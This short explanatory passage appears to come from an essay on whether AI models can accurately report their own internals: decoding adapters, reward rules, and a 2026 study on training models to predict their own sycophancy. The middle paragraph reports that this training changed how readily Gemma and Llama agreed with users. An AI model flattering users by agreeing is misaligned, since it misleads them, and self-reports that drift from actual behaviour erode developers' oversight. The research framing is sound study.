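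An adapter like this may be closer to a blood test than to introspection, because it learns from outside examples how to translate changes in a network into words. Developers may not mind, as long as the reports are true. Checking the reports is the harder problem, because the adapter learns from behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into networks, and accidental ones may look different inside the network.

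Training a model to describe itself can also change the behaviour it is describing. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict how readily they agree with what someone says. All of them got better at this, but the training also changed how readily they agreed. Google's Gemma barely changed, and its predictions stayed accurate. Meta's Llama changed most, and its predictions partly described how it behaved before the training. Developers therefore need to measure a model's behaviour again after the training, not just compare its reports with the answers it learned.

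People can learn about their reward rules by experiment, because the hypothalamus keeps rewarding them throughout life. For example, someone can try sweets and butter separately and feel the difference. A model usually can't do this, because it gets no more reward once training ends. Its developers often have the scoring program and can read the rule there, unless the score came from another network that is just as hard to interpret. But the program doesn't show them which disposition the training produced, which is what models have so far been best at reporting.
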